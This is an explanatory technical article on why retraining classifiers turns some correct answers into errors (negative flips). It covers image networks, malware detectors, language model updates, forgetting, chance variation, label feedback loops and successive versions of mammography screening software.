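The two networks in the first row had the same data, design and training recipe, and their accuracy differed by only 0.05 percentage points. Yet the second network misclassified more than 3,200 photographs that the first had classified correctly. Any update that involves training from scratch is likely to cause some random changes in which answers are correct, in addition to the effects of new data or a new design.

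The losses fall only slowly as networks improve. Moving from ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161 removed about a quarter of the errors, but still produced about one negative flip (a correct answer that became wrong) for every three corrections. Replacing AlexNet, a network from 2012, with ResNet-152 greatly improved accuracy but left a negative flip rate (NFR) of about 3%.

Adding classes caused the most lost answers. Of the photographs from the original 500 classes, the new model misclassified 8.05% that the old model had classified correctly. It also corrected 3.7%, so accuracy fell by only 4.35 points, which understates the lost answers by nearly half. Part of the reason for the losses is that extra classes leave less room between neighbouring ones. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025), this can flip even confident correct answers.

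Fine-tuning from the old weights lowered the NFR only slightly compared with training from scratch, from 3.98% to 3.28% with the doubled training set and from 8.05% to 7.96% with the added classes. The fine-tuned models were also less accurate, by 1.3 and 1.7 points. In a separate test on photographs of wild species, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned two networks from the same ImageNet weights, and the NFR between them was 7.77%.

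### Malware detectors

Retraining Android malware detectors is closer to practice than these laboratory updates to networks that nobody relied on, because new malware appears constantly and vendors have to keep updating their detectors. Ghiani and colleagues simulated this with 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malicious. They updated a small neural network every three months and, after each update, compared it with its predecessor on apps from the current and all earlier quarters. They counted malware and harmless apps separately, so newly missed malware can be told apart from new false alarms.

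When a classifier was fine-tuned only on each new quarter's apps, it stopped detecting 3.17% of the malware after an average update and raised new false alarms on 0.48% of the harmless apps. Retraining on all the data collected so far reduced these errors to 1.16% and 0.23% but did not eliminate them. On a second collection of apps, the same full retraining still lost 0.54% of the malware.

Two methods designed to limit forgetting lost 3.40% and 3.46%, which was no better than plain fine-tuning, although the rates varied too much between updates for these small differences to be meaningful. Simpler linear detectors lost up to 6.4%. Ghiani and colleagues summarise the loss as up to 3–6% of malware, but their largest network, which takes an app's sequence of instructions as input, lost 7.1% under plain fine-tuning.

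The paper sometimes describes these figures as shares of previously detected malware, but its formula divides by all the malware tested. The old version of the small network detected about 84% of that malware, so a loss of 3.17% of all malware is about 3.8% of what it had detected.

Combining malicious and harmless apps into one rate would have hidden much of the loss on malware, as accuracy does when targets are rare. In the first collection's proportions, 10,000 apps would include 1,000 malicious and 9,000 harmless ones. Plain fine-tuning would make the classifier miss about 32 malicious apps it had caught before and flag about 43 harmless ones it had cleared. Together, these new errors give a negative flip rate (NFR) of 0.75% across all the apps, which is less than a quarter of the rate for malware alone.

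### Language models

The highest published rates come from language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, mainly compared successive versions of small models with public weights, released between December 2023 and April 2025. Their negative flip rates run from 2.6% to 55.2%, but these are shares of only the questions that the old version got right. The last column below converts some of them to approximate shares of all questions.

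| Update and test | Change in accuracy (points) | Answers lost | Share of old correct answers | Share of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3, school maths | +3.1 | 31 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, school maths | +35.6 | 32 | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, multiple choice | +8.2 | 274 | 27.4% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, multiple choice | −0.6 | 277 | 29.1% | 9.2% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3, harder maths | +1.8 | 248 | 55.2% | 5.0% |

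The Mistral update lost a large share of the old version's correct answers, but the old version had solved only 449 of about 5,000 problems. The update mostly exchanged one small set of solved problems for another. Its NFR, calculated using Yan and colleagues' method, is lower than that of a ResNet-18 trained twice.

Guessing also inflates the loss rates on the multiple-choice tests. The old models got only about a third of those questions right, and some of those answers must have been luck. A new version that misses a question its predecessor guessed correctly hasn't lost any ability. On a harder science test, where the models scored not much above the 25% expected from guessing, the new versions missed between 29% and 47% of the questions the old ones had got right. A tumour detector that is right 90% of the time has far fewer lucky answers to lose, so these percentages are a poor guide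 to how many correct answers it would lose.

The Gemma update raised accuracy on school maths by more than 35 points, but the new version still failed 32 problems that the old one had solved.

### Can anyone predict which answers will flip?

If developers could tell in advance which cases were likely to flip, they could send those cases to a person or back to the old model. Uncertainty is only a partial guide. Yan and colleagues trained a group of ResNet-18 networks and used their combined predictions to estimate the uncertainty of each photograph. Negative flips tended to have high uncertainty, but so did many photographs that never flipped, and no cut-off separated the two groups cleanly.

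Sheng and Lu tested a much longer list of warning signs on language models. They scored how well each separated flips from non-flips, with the measure used in out-of-distribution tests, where 0.5 is chance. Low confidence scores from the old model worked fairly well on one multiple-choice test (0.74 to 0.84) but were close to useless on a programming test (0.44 to 0.64). Low confidence scores from the new model did better on the multiple-choice test (0.82 to 0.85).

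Those scores cover only questions that the old model got right, and picking out those questions requires the correct answers. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the score for the new model's confidence dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63. A likely reason is that low confidence is a sign that the new model is wrong, which counts as a flip only if the old model was right. When all the questions are included, both models may be wrong.

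Comparing the two versions' outputs has a similar problem. On questions the old model got right, the size of the shift in output probabilities identified flips almost perfectly, with scores of 0.94 to 1.00. This is nearly automatic, since any changed answer to such a question is a flip. On the full set, the scores were 0.67 to 0.77, because a changed answer might equally be a correction.

Still, running both versions narrows the search for negative flips. In the worked example, all 300 are among the 800 to 1,300 cases whose answers changed, so a reviewer can ignore the other 8,700 or more.

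No warning sign was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In the most successful of three trials, on a programming test, this caught 5 of 17 flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, the best warning sign caught 31% and 40% of the flips. But sending questions back also loses some of the new model's corrections, and comparing the two versions' outputs brought no net gain in either trial. Sheng and Lu chose the warning signs after seeing the results, so a developer choosing beforehand should expect to do worse.

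A correct answer's history may be a better clue to whether it will survive retraining than the model's confidence. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, Zhang (2026) fine-tuned a small vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to improve its accuracy, then compared several ways of training it to decline questions that have no valid answer. One method lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by only 0.37 percentage points, with 62 answers lost and 41 corrected among 5,626 questions. Of the 62 lost answers, 17 were among the 57 that the first round of fine-tuning had corrected. The model therefore lost 30% of its newest correct answers, compared with roughly 1% of the rest. The result comes from one model and 57 answers, but it is a good reason to retest whatever the previous update fixed.

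### Look-alikes and unfamiliar inputs

These flip rates cover only inputs that belong to one of the classifier's classes. Retraining can also change how well a system rejects inputs that belong to none of them, which needs a separate measurement.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images, before and after fine-tuning. Their system rejects an image if the network's internal description of it is too far from those of the training images. For each version of the network, they set the cut-off so that the system accepted 95% of familiar images, then counted how many unfamiliar images it also accepted. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raised accuracy from 81.70% to 85.96%.

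| Unfamiliar images | Wrongly accepted before fine-tuning | Wrongly accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wild species (iNaturalist) | 3.01% | 5.67% |
| Places | 42.78% | 43.25% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 35.96% | 36.42% |
| Textures | 35.30% | 28.04% |
| Average | 29.27% | 28.34% |

The average improved slightly, but false acceptances of wild species nearly doubled. The changes for places and scenes are about half a point, small enough that another training run might reverse them. Accuracy rose by over four points, but the results for rejection were mixed, with no general gain or collapse.

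Most of these images are not look-alikes. A closer test uses CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny photographs with different but similar classes. A system given images from the first must reject images from the second. Fort and colleagues argued in 2021 that fine-tuning was important for doing this well, so it can help with near look-alikes. But it may no longer be necessary. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a newer network with frozen weights scored 94.3%, close to the fine-tuned models (chance is 50%).

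The training recipe also matters. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet in different ways, combining each with 21 methods of rejecting unfamiliar inputs. Rejection improved with accuracy up to 76.19%, the standard recipe's accuracy, and declined very slightly beyond that (a rank correlation of −0.08). The pattern also held for the test sets closest to ImageNet's own classes. The decline is too small to conclude that accuracy harms rejection, but extra accuracy above the standard recipe's level no longer brought better rejection.

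*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports a more favourable trend across networks of many designs. More accurate networks were generally better at rejecting unfamiliar images, though results varied more above about 75% accuracy. Some of the best networks had an unfair advantage because they had already been trained on data from the same collection as the supposedly unfamiliar test images. A developer who switches to a new pre-trained network could see an illusory improvement for the same reason.

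Krumpl and colleagues found that rejection depends heavily on how well the method suits the network. Several leading methods worked best with the standard training recipe and became unreliable with others, because newer recipes change the internal patterns that these methods use. A team that retrains its classifier and keeps the old rejection method may therefore lose the ability to reject inputs, even if a different method could work on the new network.

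Vision-language models show a similar split between what they were tuned on and everything else. CLIP, a widely used model, classifies an image by comparing it with written class names, and developers often adapt it by training a short prompt that accompanies each name. *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that this can help the model separate known from unknown images for the classes used in tuning, but that performance drops significantly for other classes and styles. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that tuning prompts for accuracy does not necessarily make CLIP better at spotting outliers.

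Training a model to reject more can make it lose correct answers. When Zhang used ordinary fine-tuning to teach the vision-language model to decline, the share of unanswerable questions it correctly declined rose from 55% to 87%. It also lost 140 correct answers to ordinary questions and gained 33. A single pooled score would show a large improvement, because the model handled some 1,650 more unanswerable questions correctly, but a user who mostly asks answerable questions could be worse off.

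The image studies above report only overall rejection rates, which, like accuracy, show only the net change. The improvement on textures, for instance, means the fine-tuned DINOv2 system newly rejected at least 7% of those images, but it may also have newly accepted others that the old system rejected. The malware study comes closest to a proper count, with 0.48% of harmless apps newly flagged per update under plain fine-tuning, but most harmless apps look nothing like malware. To get the figure for look-alikes, developers would have to run both versions on the same hard negatives and count those that only the new version accepts.

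## Why does training on new data change the answers to old cases?

Training a classifier further on look-alikes labelled as non-targets can correct its tendency to accept them, but it can also make the classifier reject real targets. A neural network computes all its answers from the same weights, so a change that corrects its answer to one input also changes its scores for others. Old answers can also change because of chance, added classes, or shifts in what the training data contain or how people label them. More data removes some of these causes and makes others worse.

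### One training step by hand

Take one old example and one new one. Let a be the gradient of the loss on the old example, which lists how fast that loss rises as each weight increases, and let b be the same for the new example. A step of gradient descent on the new example changes the weights from w to w − ηb, where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss L on the old example changes by slope times movement, summed over all the weights:

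L(w − ηb) − L(w) ≈ −η (a · b).

The dot product a · b multiplies the loss gradients of the old and new examples weight by weight and adds up the results. Training on the new example lowers the old example's loss if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative. In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018), Riemer, Cases and colleagues call the first case transfer and the second interference. Because a · b equals b · a, two examples that interfere do so whichever comes first. If two examples depend on entirely separate weights, the dot product is zero and training on one does not affect the other.

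A classifier with two weights is small enough to check by hand. It computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and accepts an input if s is above zero. Training converts the score into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) and uses the logistic loss, whose gradient with respect to the weights is (p − y)x. Here y is 1 for a target and 0 for anything else.

Suppose the weights are (1, 0.2). An old target at (1, −1) scores 0.8, so the classifier accepts it. It also accepts a look-alike at (1, −0.5), which scores 0.9. The developers label the look-alike 0 and train on it alone. The classifier gives the look-alike a 0.71 probability of being a target, so the gradient is about (0.71, −0.36), and one step with learning rate η = 1 moves the weights to about (0.29, 0.56).

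| Input | Score before | After one step | After two steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old target (1, −1) | 0.80 | −0.27 | −1.02 |
| Look-alike (1, −0.5) | 0.90 | 0.01 | −0.62 |

After one training step, the classifier rejects the real target and still narrowly accepts the look-alike. A second step makes it reject the look-alike but lowers the target's score further.

The old target's gradient was (−0.31, 0.31), so the dot product was −0.33 and the formula predicts a rise of 0.33 in the target's loss. The loss actually rose by 0.46, because a straight-line approximation is inaccurate for a step as large as η = 1. With η = 0.1, the predicted rise is 0.033 and the actual rise is 0.034.

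In this classifier the dot product factors into (p_old − y_old)(p_new − y_new)(x_old · x_new). The last factor measures how similar the inputs are, and opposite labels make the product of the first two negative. So interference is worst between inputs that look alike but have different labels. Developers most want to add these look-alikes, but they are also the examples most likely to make the classifier worse at recognising similar targets. Something similar holds in a deep network, with the score's gradients in place of the raw inputs.

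The first factors also show that confident mistakes cause large steps. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a general version of this, in which the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss limits how much one step can raise the loss on old cases. The riskiest steps therefore tend to come early, when the model still gets much of the new data wrong.

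Common optimisers blend in earlier gradients and rescale the step for each weight, so most training steps don't follow the current gradient exactly. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) therefore compares the old examples' gradients with the step the optimiser took. It finds that a single step can make a model better at telling its old answers apart while lowering the total probability it gives them. For example, an image classifier might separate cats from dogs better than before but label more of both as "lorry".

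Researchers have also measured such conflicts in working classifiers. *Affect and Effect* (2026) trained a network to recognise emotions from brain recordings, one person after another, and found that the gradients for successive people interfered with each other. The interference persisted even when the training method limited changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier people.

### Catastrophic forgetting, and which training forgets less

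Severe interference has been known since at least 1989, when McCloskey and Cohen reported in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* that a small network taught to add one to a number forgot how once it learned to add two. In 1991, according to *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021), Robert French proposed measuring the problem by how much different inputs activate the same units. Kirkpatrick and colleagues brought the subject into deep learning with *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced a method that penalises changes to weights important for earlier tasks.

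That method suggests that forgetting depends on how far the important weights move. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested this against other explanations. They trained a small network on pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could answer "2" to a picture of an 8. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

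Some of their networks learned from fixed labels, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Others used reinforcement learning, in which the network produces its own answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning forgot less. The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

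KL = Σₖ p_old(k) log [p_old(k) / p_new(k)],

which measures how far the new model's probabilities for each answer k have moved from the old model's, averaged over inputs from the new task.

| Change between old and new model | Share of the variation in forgetting it explains (R²) |
| --- | --- |
| KL divergence of the outputs, as above | 0.96 |
| The same with old and new swapped | 0.93 |
| Size of the weight change | 0.34 |
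| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |

So the size of a weight change doesn't reliably indicate whether it will do damage. The KL divergence is also convenient because measuring it requires no old data. In language models the fit was weaker (0.71), and Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't yet explain why a shift on the new task should disrupt the old one. Their measure predicts a loss of average accuracy but doesn't identify which cases will get a different answer.

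Reinforcement learning shifts the outputs less than training on fixed labels because it strengthens correct answers that the model already tends to give, while fixed labels pull the model towards whichever correct answer the labeller chose. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the old model's outputs, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also protected old skills about as well without its penalties for wrong answers, which another group had credited for the protection.

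*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also concludes that training on the model's own current outputs is the main protection against forgetting. Fine-tuning only on the original model's outputs led to severe forgetting, while generating fresh outputs during training led to little or none. Closeness to the old outputs does not seem to fully explain this difference, since it should have made the original model's answers among the safest data to train on.

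In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (October 2026) proved that training can cause forgetting even when every label is correct. Their classifier has two classes, each with several equally good wordings, such as "4" and "four", and it outputs the highest-scoring wording. Suppose the training labels nearly always use the same wording for the first class but vary the wording for the second. Supervised fine-tuning then raises the score of that one wording well above the others in its class, and the classifier starts to output it for inputs near the boundary that belong to the second class. Reinforcement learning, which rewards every correct wording equally, does not create this preference. The proof covers a linear model that starts with no errors and no preferences among wordings, and its lower bound on the damage holds only for a limited period of training.

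A tumour detector doesn't necessarily need reinforcement learning. When each class has only one label, there are no alternative wordings to choose between, and in Liang and colleagues' equations the two methods then change the weights in the same direction with different step sizes. Reinforcement learning's advantage should matter more for classifiers built on language models, or for ones with overlapping labels such as "car" and "saloon".

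How much a classifier forgets also depends on which parts of its weights training changes and how long training lasts. *Least but not Last* (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier on another collection of object photographs, adjusting only one slice of the weight matrices in each run. The slices ranged from the directions a matrix amplifies most to those it amplifies least. Training the slices at either end caused more forgetting than training those in the middle, and longer training widened the gap.

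### Chance

Some answers change after an update because of chance rather than the new data. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained small image networks repeatedly, holding one factor fixed at a time, to find the source of this randomness.

| Held fixed between runs | Images on which two runs disagreed |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8.0% |
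| Order of the training data | 7.9% |
| Starting weights | 5.7% |
| Both, on an ordinary processor | 0% |
| Both, on a graphics processor (GPU) | 3.7% |

Reusing the old random seed does not guarantee the old answers. A GPU can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and the weights of supposedly identical runs have diverged within 100 steps. Researchers have also found that changing a single bit of the starting weights can produce as much disagreement as a completely different random start. New training examples disturb training far more than a one-bit change does.

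Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained one network design 60,000 times on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy, but a run's advantage on some images barely carried over to others. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half of the test images beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half. The runs were about equally good but made different mistakes. One picture was classified correctly in 36% of runs and another in 61%, and whether a run got one right was almost unrelated to whether it got the other right.

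This lets us estimate how many flips chance alone causes. If a share e of runs gets an image wrong, the probability that one run gets it right and the next gets it wrong is (1 − e)e. Jordan's formula for the spread in accuracy adds up this probability over all the test images. For 10,000 test images, it predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, which makes the sum about 210. Retraining this network with a new seed would therefore turn about 210 correct answers into errors, while accuracy would typically move by only about 0.2 points.

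Medical classifiers have the same problem, often on a larger scale. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, fine-tuned sets of 50 networks that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Nearly all the networks in a set were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. Yet the share of images on which at least one of the 50 disagreed with the others ran from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. (One dissenter among 50 is a strict standard, so two particular networks would disagree much less often.)

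Random variation matters most for cases near the decision threshold. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained models 100 times on simulated patients and on records of heart attack patients. For neural networks, changing only the random seed moved individual risk estimates about as much as drawing a new training set. Logistic regression was about as accurate on average, and its individual estimates varied much less. This is because its loss has a single lowest point, which a good solver reaches from any starting point.

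Chance affects some images more than others. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, fine-tuned networks on retinal scans and bird photographs and checked every training image after each pass through the data. Some images kept switching between right and wrong, and these were partly the same images from run to run, with rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.59. The overlap was smaller between two different network designs than between two runs of the same design. Changing the architecture may therefore change which cases are at risk, although these results concern training images within a single run, not old cases after an update.

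### New classes crowd the old ones

The margin of an image is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 3.0 for "cat" and 1.0 for "deer", the runner-up, so its margin is 2.0. If the developers add the class "dog" and the photograph scores 2.7 for it, the margin shrinks to 0.3, and a slight shift in the scores can change the answer to "dog".

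In practice, training on new classes also changes the scores for the old classes, which is why some old errors disappear. If the old scores stayed fixed, adding classes could only reduce accuracy on images of the old classes, because a new class could outscore a right answer but couldn't correct a wrong one.

Most experiments with added classes train the new network from scratch, so chance also affects the results. One experiment in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* comes closer to isolating the effect of crowding by the new classes. The researchers took a network already trained on ImageNet, kept its internal features fixed, and trained only the final layer, first on 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and then on all 100. The error rate on the original 50 rose from 13.3% to 19.4%. The features were identical in both versions, and training a single layer involves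 little randomness, so the added classes probably account for most of the rise.

### A different mix of examples

The share of targets in the training data affects every score. For a classifier that outputs accurate probabilities, Bayes' rule gives

log-odds of a target = log [p(x | target) / p(x | non-target)] + log [π / (1 − π)],

where π is the share of targets among the training examples. The first term is the evidence in the image. The second is the same for every image.

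A classifier trained on equal numbers of tumours and healthy cases might give a shadow on a mammogram an 80% probability of being a tumour, or odds of 4 to 1. The developers then add enough healthy cases that only one in ten cases is a tumour, and retrain it. The prior log-odds of a tumour fall from 0 to log(1/9), about −2.2, which lowers the odds for this shadow to 4 to 9 and the probability to 31%. The classifier now rejects the shadow at a threshold of 50%, although the shadow itself hasn't changed.

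A pure shift of this kind doesn't change the ranking of the images, so lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would restore every old decision. Real networks follow the formula only roughly, because retraining also changes which features they detect in the image. Adding thousands of hard negatives will still tend to lower their scores in the same way.

### New labels, and labels that the classifier helped to make

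Sometimes an old answer changes because people changed the definition of a correct answer. Ghiani and colleagues used two collections of Android apps that define malware differently. One counts an app as malware if at least ten antivirus scanners flag it, and the other requires only four. Both count an app as harmless only if no scanner flags it, so an app flagged by six scanners is malware in one collection and absent from the other. A vendor that switched from the stricter rule to the looser one would train its detector to flag doubtful apps, those flagged by four to nine scanners, that were missing from its earlier training data.

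Correcting individual labels can make an improvement look like an error. If doctors decide that a growth once labelled malignant is benign, and a new classifier learns this, its changed answer counts as a negative flip under the old label and a positive flip under the corrected one. Testers should therefore usually score both the old and new classifiers against the corrected labels.

A harder problem arises when the classifier's decisions determine the labels it later learns from. Suppose doctors only biopsy growths that a detector reports, and the hospital records everything else as healthy. Of 100 growths with a certain unusual appearance, 60 are cancers, and the current detector reports half of the cancers. The next training set labels 30 of these growths as cancer and 70 as healthy. A model that learns those labels accurately will give such growths a 30% probability of cancer. With a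 threshold of 50%, it will report none of them, and the following training set will label all 60 cancers as healthy.

Each version in this loop would score well on data labelled in the same way, because the test labels contain the same mistakes. The example is deliberately extreme. In real screening programmes, human readers also refer patients, and many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, so some wrong labels get corrected.

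### When more data helps

Interference depends on which data the developers add. In the two-weight example, adding more look-alikes would only push the old target's score further below zero. But the weights (−3, −4) give the target a score of 1 and the look-alike −1, so the classifier can get both right, and training on both together would lead it to weights that do. Such interference largely disappears if the old examples stay in the training set, but keeping everything isn't always practical. Ghiani and colleagues say that full retraining of malware detectors quickly becomes infeasible as the data pile up, with some 450,000 new malicious samples a day.

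Chance variation between training runs shrinks only as fast as the error rate. Lockfisch and colleagues cite earlier work showing that two independently trained networks disagree on roughly as many cases as each gets wrong. Their own comparison of smaller and larger networks fits this. On breast ultrasounds, the larger network raised accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 12.8 points. On X-rays, accuracy and overall agreement barely changed, though 5% of the images switched between stable and unstable. Extra data should have a similar effect, reducing disagreement where it corrects errors and doing little for images that are inherently ambiguous.

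More images per class can also help a network place the boundaries between classes after new ones are added. But the new classes are still possible answers for old images, and some photographs could show either a cat or a dog.

More training data doesn't correct for changes in the mix of cases or the labels, because those changes are systematic. A classifier trained on a million examples instead of a thousand only learns the new share of tumours, or the hospital's mistaken "healthy" labels, more precisely. Breaking the feedback loop requires labels that don't depend on the classifier's decisions. These could come from biopsies of a random sample of the growths it rejected, where that is ethical, or from following patients for years to see who develops cancer.

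## What has happened when recognition systems in use were updated?

Few public records compare two versions of a classifier that people rely on. The most informative come from breast screening, where registries keep old mammograms and later record which women had cancer. In some other cases, the classifier's results changed because the mammography machines changed. Several of Microsoft's email filters have also started rejecting ordinary messages.

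### Two versions of Transpara

Transpara, a commercial program from ScreenPoint Medical, gives each mammography examination a score from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018. Two radiologists had read each examination at the time, and screening had found 737 cancers. Another 200 were interval cancers, diagnosed within two years after a screening that had not found them.

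The new version was better on average. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen examination with cancer scores higher than one without, rose from 0.949 to 0.976 for the cancers found at screening. It rose from 0.908 to 0.928 when interval cancers were included.

Because both versions scored the same images, Larsen and colleagues could also count the cancers that moved into or out of the top score.

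| Examinations | Total | Top score, version 1.7 | Top score, version 2.1 | Gained the top score | Lost it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening | 737 | 642 | 689 | 58 | 11 |
| Interval cancers | 200 | 90 | 89 | 23 | 24 |
| Recalled by radiologists, no cancer found | 3,071 | 774 | 963 | not given | not given |
| All examinations | 117,709 | 11,963 | 12,605 | not given | not given |

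If a top score counts as reporting a cancer, the 11 cancers in the first row are negative flips. They make up 1.5% of the cancers found at screening, or 1.7% of those the old version put in the top band. If the two versions' misses had been unrelated, about 42 cancers would have been negative flips. The relative negative flip rate is the ratio of 11 to 42, or about 26%, which is close to what Yan and colleagues measured for most of their ImageNet updates. With only 11 cases, the similarity may be a coincidence.

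Of the 11 cancers that lost a top score, ten were invasive, and six of those ten were grade 3, the most aggressive grade. Among all the invasive cancers found at screening, about 24% were grade 3. Of the 45 invasive cancers with a recorded grade that gained a top score, 23 were grade 1 and only nine were grade 3. The update therefore added a net 21 grade 1, 11 grade 2 and three grade 3 cancers to the top band. The pattern could be chance, because ten tumours are few and Larsen and colleagues compared many characteristics. It is still worth checking in the next comparison, because a plain count of cancers treats a slow-growing tumour the same as a dangerous one.

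The number of interval cancers with a top score barely changed, from 90 to 89, although 47 of the 200 had moved into or out of the top band. The new version did not flag 27% of the interval cancers that the old one had flagged.

Some of those 24 losses were probably never real detections. Roughly one examination in ten gets a top score, so about 20 of the 200 would have had one by chance. Both radiologists had also read 20 of the 24 as normal. Larsen and colleagues cite earlier research in which readers could have caught only 20–30% of interval cancers. They suggest that the maximum share a program can identify may lie between 33% (the cancers both versions flagged) and 44.5% (those the new version flagged). But 113 of the 200, or 56.5%, got a top score from at least one version. Chance accounts for part of that figure, though perhaps not for all of the excess over 44.5%.

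### What the change would mean for patients

Larsen and colleagues computed these scores years after the screenings, so the scores did not affect anyone's care. The effect of the update would depend on how a hospital uses the program.

In MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish city of Malmö, one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. This approach found 29% more cancers than having two radiologists read every examination. The trial used version 1.7. Larsen and colleagues think version 2.1 might do even better, which is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

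Under the Malmö rule, the 11 downgraded cancers would each be read by one radiologist instead of two. Three of them had looked suspicious to both Norwegian radiologists, so a single reader would probably have caught those anyway. The 58 upgraded cancers would gain a second reader. For 23 of them, only one of the two radiologists had seen anything wrong, and a second reader matters most in such cases. On these numbers, the update looks beneficial for the screening programme as a whole, although it would leave a few women worse off.

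A hospital that used low scores to skip a human reading would care about the low end of the scale instead. The number of cancers with scores of 1 to 7 fell from 32 to 10 among those found at screening, but rose from 61 to 67 among interval cancers.

### Look-alikes that had fooled radiologists

The 3,071 examinations in the table's third row are naturally occurring look-alikes for cancer. Each concerned radiologists enough that they recalled the woman, but further tests found no cancer. The number with a top score rose 24%, from 774 to 963. Among the roughly 113,700 examinations that led to neither a recall nor a cancer diagnosis, the number with a top score rose by only about 4%.

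The look-alikes are less than 3% of the examinations without cancer, so the extra top scores among them hardly change the averages. If a top score counts as a positive result, specificity fell from about 90.4% to 89.9%. The 189 extra look-alikes are a net increase, so more than 189 may have newly reached the top score.

One possible explanation is that version 2.1 agrees more closely with radiologists. It gave higher scores to the cancers they had found and to the false alarms they had raised, but it did no better on the cancers they had missed. This pattern could come from training labels that partly reflect radiologists' decisions, or from a general improvement in detecting visible irregularities, cancerous or not. The scores alone are not enough to tell which. Larsen and colleagues did not check where on the image each version had placed its marks. In an earlier study, however, they found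 that Transpara had marked the right spot in every screen-detected cancer with a top score.

People outside ScreenPoint also cannot tell which part of the update caused the changes. The company changed the network's architecture, added training data from more equipment makers and breast centres, and changed how it sampled the data. Retraining the old architecture from a new random start would also have caused some flips. To separate these causes, the company would have to train the old architecture on the new data and the new architecture on the old data, several times each, and run all the copies on the same examinations.

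The images also came from a single model of Siemens machine at two centres. Training data from more manufacturers might help most on other makes of machine, so the Norwegian figures could understate the benefit of the update. They also would not show any losses on those other makes.

### Comparisons from Britain and Moscow

Larsen and colleagues cite only one earlier comparison of successive versions of a mammography program. In that study, *Keeping AI on Track*, British researchers ran two versions of Lunit Insight MMG on 600 cases from PERFORMS, a scheme that the National Health Service (NHS) uses to test the people who read its screening mammograms. The cases are deliberately difficult, and pathology results had confirmed the answers. Neither the AUC, which was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one, nor the sensitivity differed significantly. Specificity was 87.4% for the old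 version and 88.2% for the new one, compared with an average of 79.0% for human readers. Amedeo, an index of medical papers, lists a later correction to the study, which may affect these figures.

A ready-made test like this gives results quickly, while in ordinary screening it can take years to learn who had cancer. It is good at catching a large general decline. But test sets full of cancers and difficult images are a poor guide to how many healthy women a program would flag in a normal week.

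*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) describes how a city testing centre in Moscow followed one program, Celsus Mammography, through five versions. Testers checked it on 100 examinations, half of them abnormal, and sent the results to the developer, who then revised the program.

| Version | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
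| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.14 | 0.73 | 62% | 84% | 73% |
| 0.15 | 0.81 | 68% | 84% | 76% |
| 0.16 | 0.91 | 84% | 86% | 85% |
| 0.17 | 0.94 | 92% | 78% | 85% |
| 0.18 | 0.91 | 85% | 93% | 89% |

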